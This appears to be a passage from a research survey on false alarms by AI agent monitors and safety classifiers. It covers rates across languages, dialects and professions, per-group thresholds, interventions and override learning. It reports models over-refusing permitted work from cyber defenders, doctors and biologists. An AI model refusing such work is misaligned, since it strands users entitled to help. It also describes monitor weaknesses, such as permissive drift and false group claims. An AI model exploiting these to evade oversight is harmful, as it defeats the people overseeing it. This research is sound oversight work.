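*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) compared agent monitors' decisions across languages and found smaller differences than this. The false-alarm rate rose significantly for seven monitors in Turkish, for five in German and for none in French. In Swahili and Amharic, five small monitors flagged 0.9 percentage points more harmless cases on average. That increase is minor for a monitor that already flags 20% of good actions, but it would nearly double a rate of 1%. Two of the small monitors became more likely to block, while another missed more of the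 harmful cases.

The cause of false refusals can also differ by language. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examined requests to rewrite hateful text in neutral terms, a harmless task that models sometimes refuse. Refusal rates were elevated in Spanish, and for one model over 30% of the wrongly refused Spanish texts contained swear words, compared with at most about 8% in French. Training a model to tolerate swear words might therefore reduce false refusals much more in Spanish than in French.

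Much of the evidence on dialect comes from content moderation rather than from monitors that supervise agents. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reviews studies in which moderation systems systematically flagged African American English as offensive. A monitor trained on similar data could do the same, but those studies don't give a false-alarm rate for today's assistants.

The largest differences are by profession. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in which people defend computer systems against attack. Three language models refused 12.2% of them overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% to 19.5% by model. These were the models' own refusals, not alarms from a separate monitor, but they have the same effect on a defender.

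Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. The paper calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. But the overall refusal rate was 12.2%, so only about 5% of requests can have contained such words, and those requests account for roughly one refusal in eight. Removing the sensitivity to these words would leave most of the false refusals in place.

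Differences can be just as large within one profession. In July 2026, before Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found refusals on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On a benchmark of rare diseases, the assistant refused nearly all cases of inherited metabolic disease but answered many more about autoimmune diseases that begin in adulthood. A metabolic specialist would therefore have been refused much more often than a rheumatologist, and an average across doctors would have hidden that difference.

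More false refusals don't always bring more protection. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 refused to screen 37 of 100 harmless biological sequences and 57 of 100 stand-ins for toxins. Claude Opus 4.8 refused fewer of the harmless sequences (18) and more of the stand-ins (71).

### A threshold for each group

Designers can calibrate the monitor's threshold separately for each group, so that a conformal limit can apply within every group instead of only on average across groups.

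A developer who sets a 5% limit for each group needs 19 good runs from that group, or 59 to be 95% sure that the limit holds. If a group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample has to contain about 5,900 good runs to include 59 from that group. Combining ten languages, ten professions and two levels of risk gives 200 groups, which require 11,800 good runs even if the runs are spread evenly. A large service has enough traffic, but someone still has to determine which runs were good.

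Raising a group's threshold also makes the monitor miss more of that group's failures. Suppose failure scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Good runs by most users centre on 0, good runs by the tenth user centre on 2.1, and failing runs by anyone centre on 3.5. A shared threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of good runs by most users and 41% of good runs by the tenth user, as in the example above.

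| | Shared threshold: false alarms | Shared threshold: failures caught | Separate thresholds: false alarms | Separate thresholds: failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine users in ten | 1% | 88% | 5% | 97% |
| The tenth user | 41% | 88% | 5% | 40% |

Separate thresholds equalise the false alarms, but the monitor now misses most of the tenth user's failures, and the other nine users see five times as many false alarms as before. The score barely separates the tenth user's good runs from failing ones, so changing the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Better training examples from that user's kind of work could reduce both.

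The system also has to identify which group a user belongs to. Language is easy to detect, but profession usually isn't, and guessing someone's dialect in order to treat them differently raises privacy and discrimination concerns. If a group gets a more lenient threshold, attackers will claim to belong to it.

### Two users with different failure rates

Equal error rates don't guarantee equal results. Suppose intervening recovers 25% of failing runs and disrupts 10% of succeeding ones for everybody. For a user whose runs fail 10% of the time, the success rate changes by

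0.10 × 0.25 − 0.90 × 0.10 = −6.5 points.

For a user whose runs fail 50% of the time, it changes by

0.50 × 0.25 − 0.50 × 0.10 = +7.5 points.

The first user's success rate drops from 90% to 83.5%, and the second's rises from 50% to 57.5%. If both do the same number of runs, the average gain is half a percentage point, so the monitor would appear to do almost nothing in an overall test. With these rates, intervening helps only users who fail more than about 29% of the time (0.10/0.35).

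Differences of this size occur on LIBERO-Plus, where π0 failed 35.7% of its runs and OpenVLA failed 71.1%. At the same recovery and disruption rates, intervening would add about 2.5 points to π0's success rate and 15 to OpenVLA's. In practice the recovery and disruption rates would differ too, since a weak policy may fail again after a rescue.

A developer could turn on intervention only for users whose failure rate is above the break-even rate of 29%. Fifty runs are enough to classify both users in the example, because five failures are compatible with a true failure rate of roughly 3% to 22%, and 25 failures with a rate of 36% to 64%. A user with 13 failures in 50 runs could be on either side of 29%. The monitor has to run without intervening while the developer counts failures, because interventions would change the outcomes.

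This rule makes sense when a failure wastes only the user's own time. If a failed run can delete a colleague's data, a low failure rate isn't enough reason to turn the monitor off, and the user shouldn't make that decision alone.

### Settings, questions and overrides

Letting each organisation describe its own systems is the most direct way to tell a monitor what is permitted. In auto mode, administrators and developers do this in ordinary prose. Anthropic suggests that a thorough description should cover the company's code hosts, storage, internal domains and services, where it keeps sensitive data and who may see it, and which systems count as production. Until someone specifies the production systems, the classifier treats anything with "prod" in its name as sensitive. This default could cause many of the false alarms that AmPermBench found on production systems, although Anthropic may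 have changed the rules since that test.

The description takes effort to write and goes out of date when systems change. Claude Code can draft one, with some loss of privacy. It reads the project's configuration and the names of hosts, storage and commands from recent sessions, but not the user's messages. With permission, it also reads the first word of each command in the user's shell history and the names of other code repositories on the computer.

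Exceptions can weaken safety. A developer's personal exception can override one of the organisation's ordinary blocking rules, so an organisation that wants a firm limit has to set it in a separate list that applies before the classifier. A custom list that omits the marker for the default rules also removes the built-in rules of that type, including the one against leaking data. Anthropic ignores classifier settings stored inside a project, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own permissions.

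Such settings work well for stable facts, such as which storage belongs to the company, but less well for AmPermBench's cases, where permission depends on the current request and on who owns a particular job.

Ji and colleagues suggest asking the user to confirm high-risk operations instead of blocking them outright. On the production half of their test, the classifier blocked 35 actions, 19 correctly and 16 wrongly. Had it asked instead, an attentive user could have cleared all 16 false alarms. But the hired testers in Anthropic's study refused only about 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier would have blocked. At that rate, users would stop about 3 of the 19 over-reaching actions. People may answer a rare, specific question more carefully than a routine one, which is a good reason to ask few of them. The 56 over-reaching actions that the classifier missed would still go through,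 because they would not trigger a question.

*Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that a system can estimate what a user wants but cannot verify it, and recommends that the system show its estimate and how confident it is in that estimate. For an ambiguous deletion, the system could list the exact branches and mark those whose owner is uncertain. This gives the user a specific list to check, although reading it takes longer than clicking "approve".

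A monitor could also learn from overrides, treating each one as evidence of a false alarm. This takes no extra work from the user, but it requires the company to store what people were doing when the alarm went off. Careless overrides would also mislabel correct alarms. A system that learned from the testers' approvals in Anthropic's study would have recorded about 85% of the classifier's correct alarms as false. Learning from overrides alone would make the monitor steadily more permissive, because users override only actions that it blocked, and the dangerous actions it missed never enter the data.

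Requiring a person to review each proposed exception reduces that risk but takes more work. Adding a second monitor can lead to more rejections of permitted requests. When Jing and colleagues ran Safeguard after Qwen3.5-27B and required both to approve each request, the pair stopped the one forbidden request that Qwen had let through but rejected another 171 permitted ones.

Any change to a monitor can also make it block permitted requests that it used to allow, without the totals showing it. Jing and colleagues changed how two monitors had to format their decisions. In five of six runs, some permitted requests that had been blocked now went through, while others that had gone through were now blocked. The net effect ranged from 3 fewer permitted requests going through to 27 more, out of 80. They therefore compare the result for each request before and after a change. A developer who loosens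 a rule after an override can likewise retest the request that was wrongly blocked, a forbidden version of the same operation, and the permitted requests that went through before.
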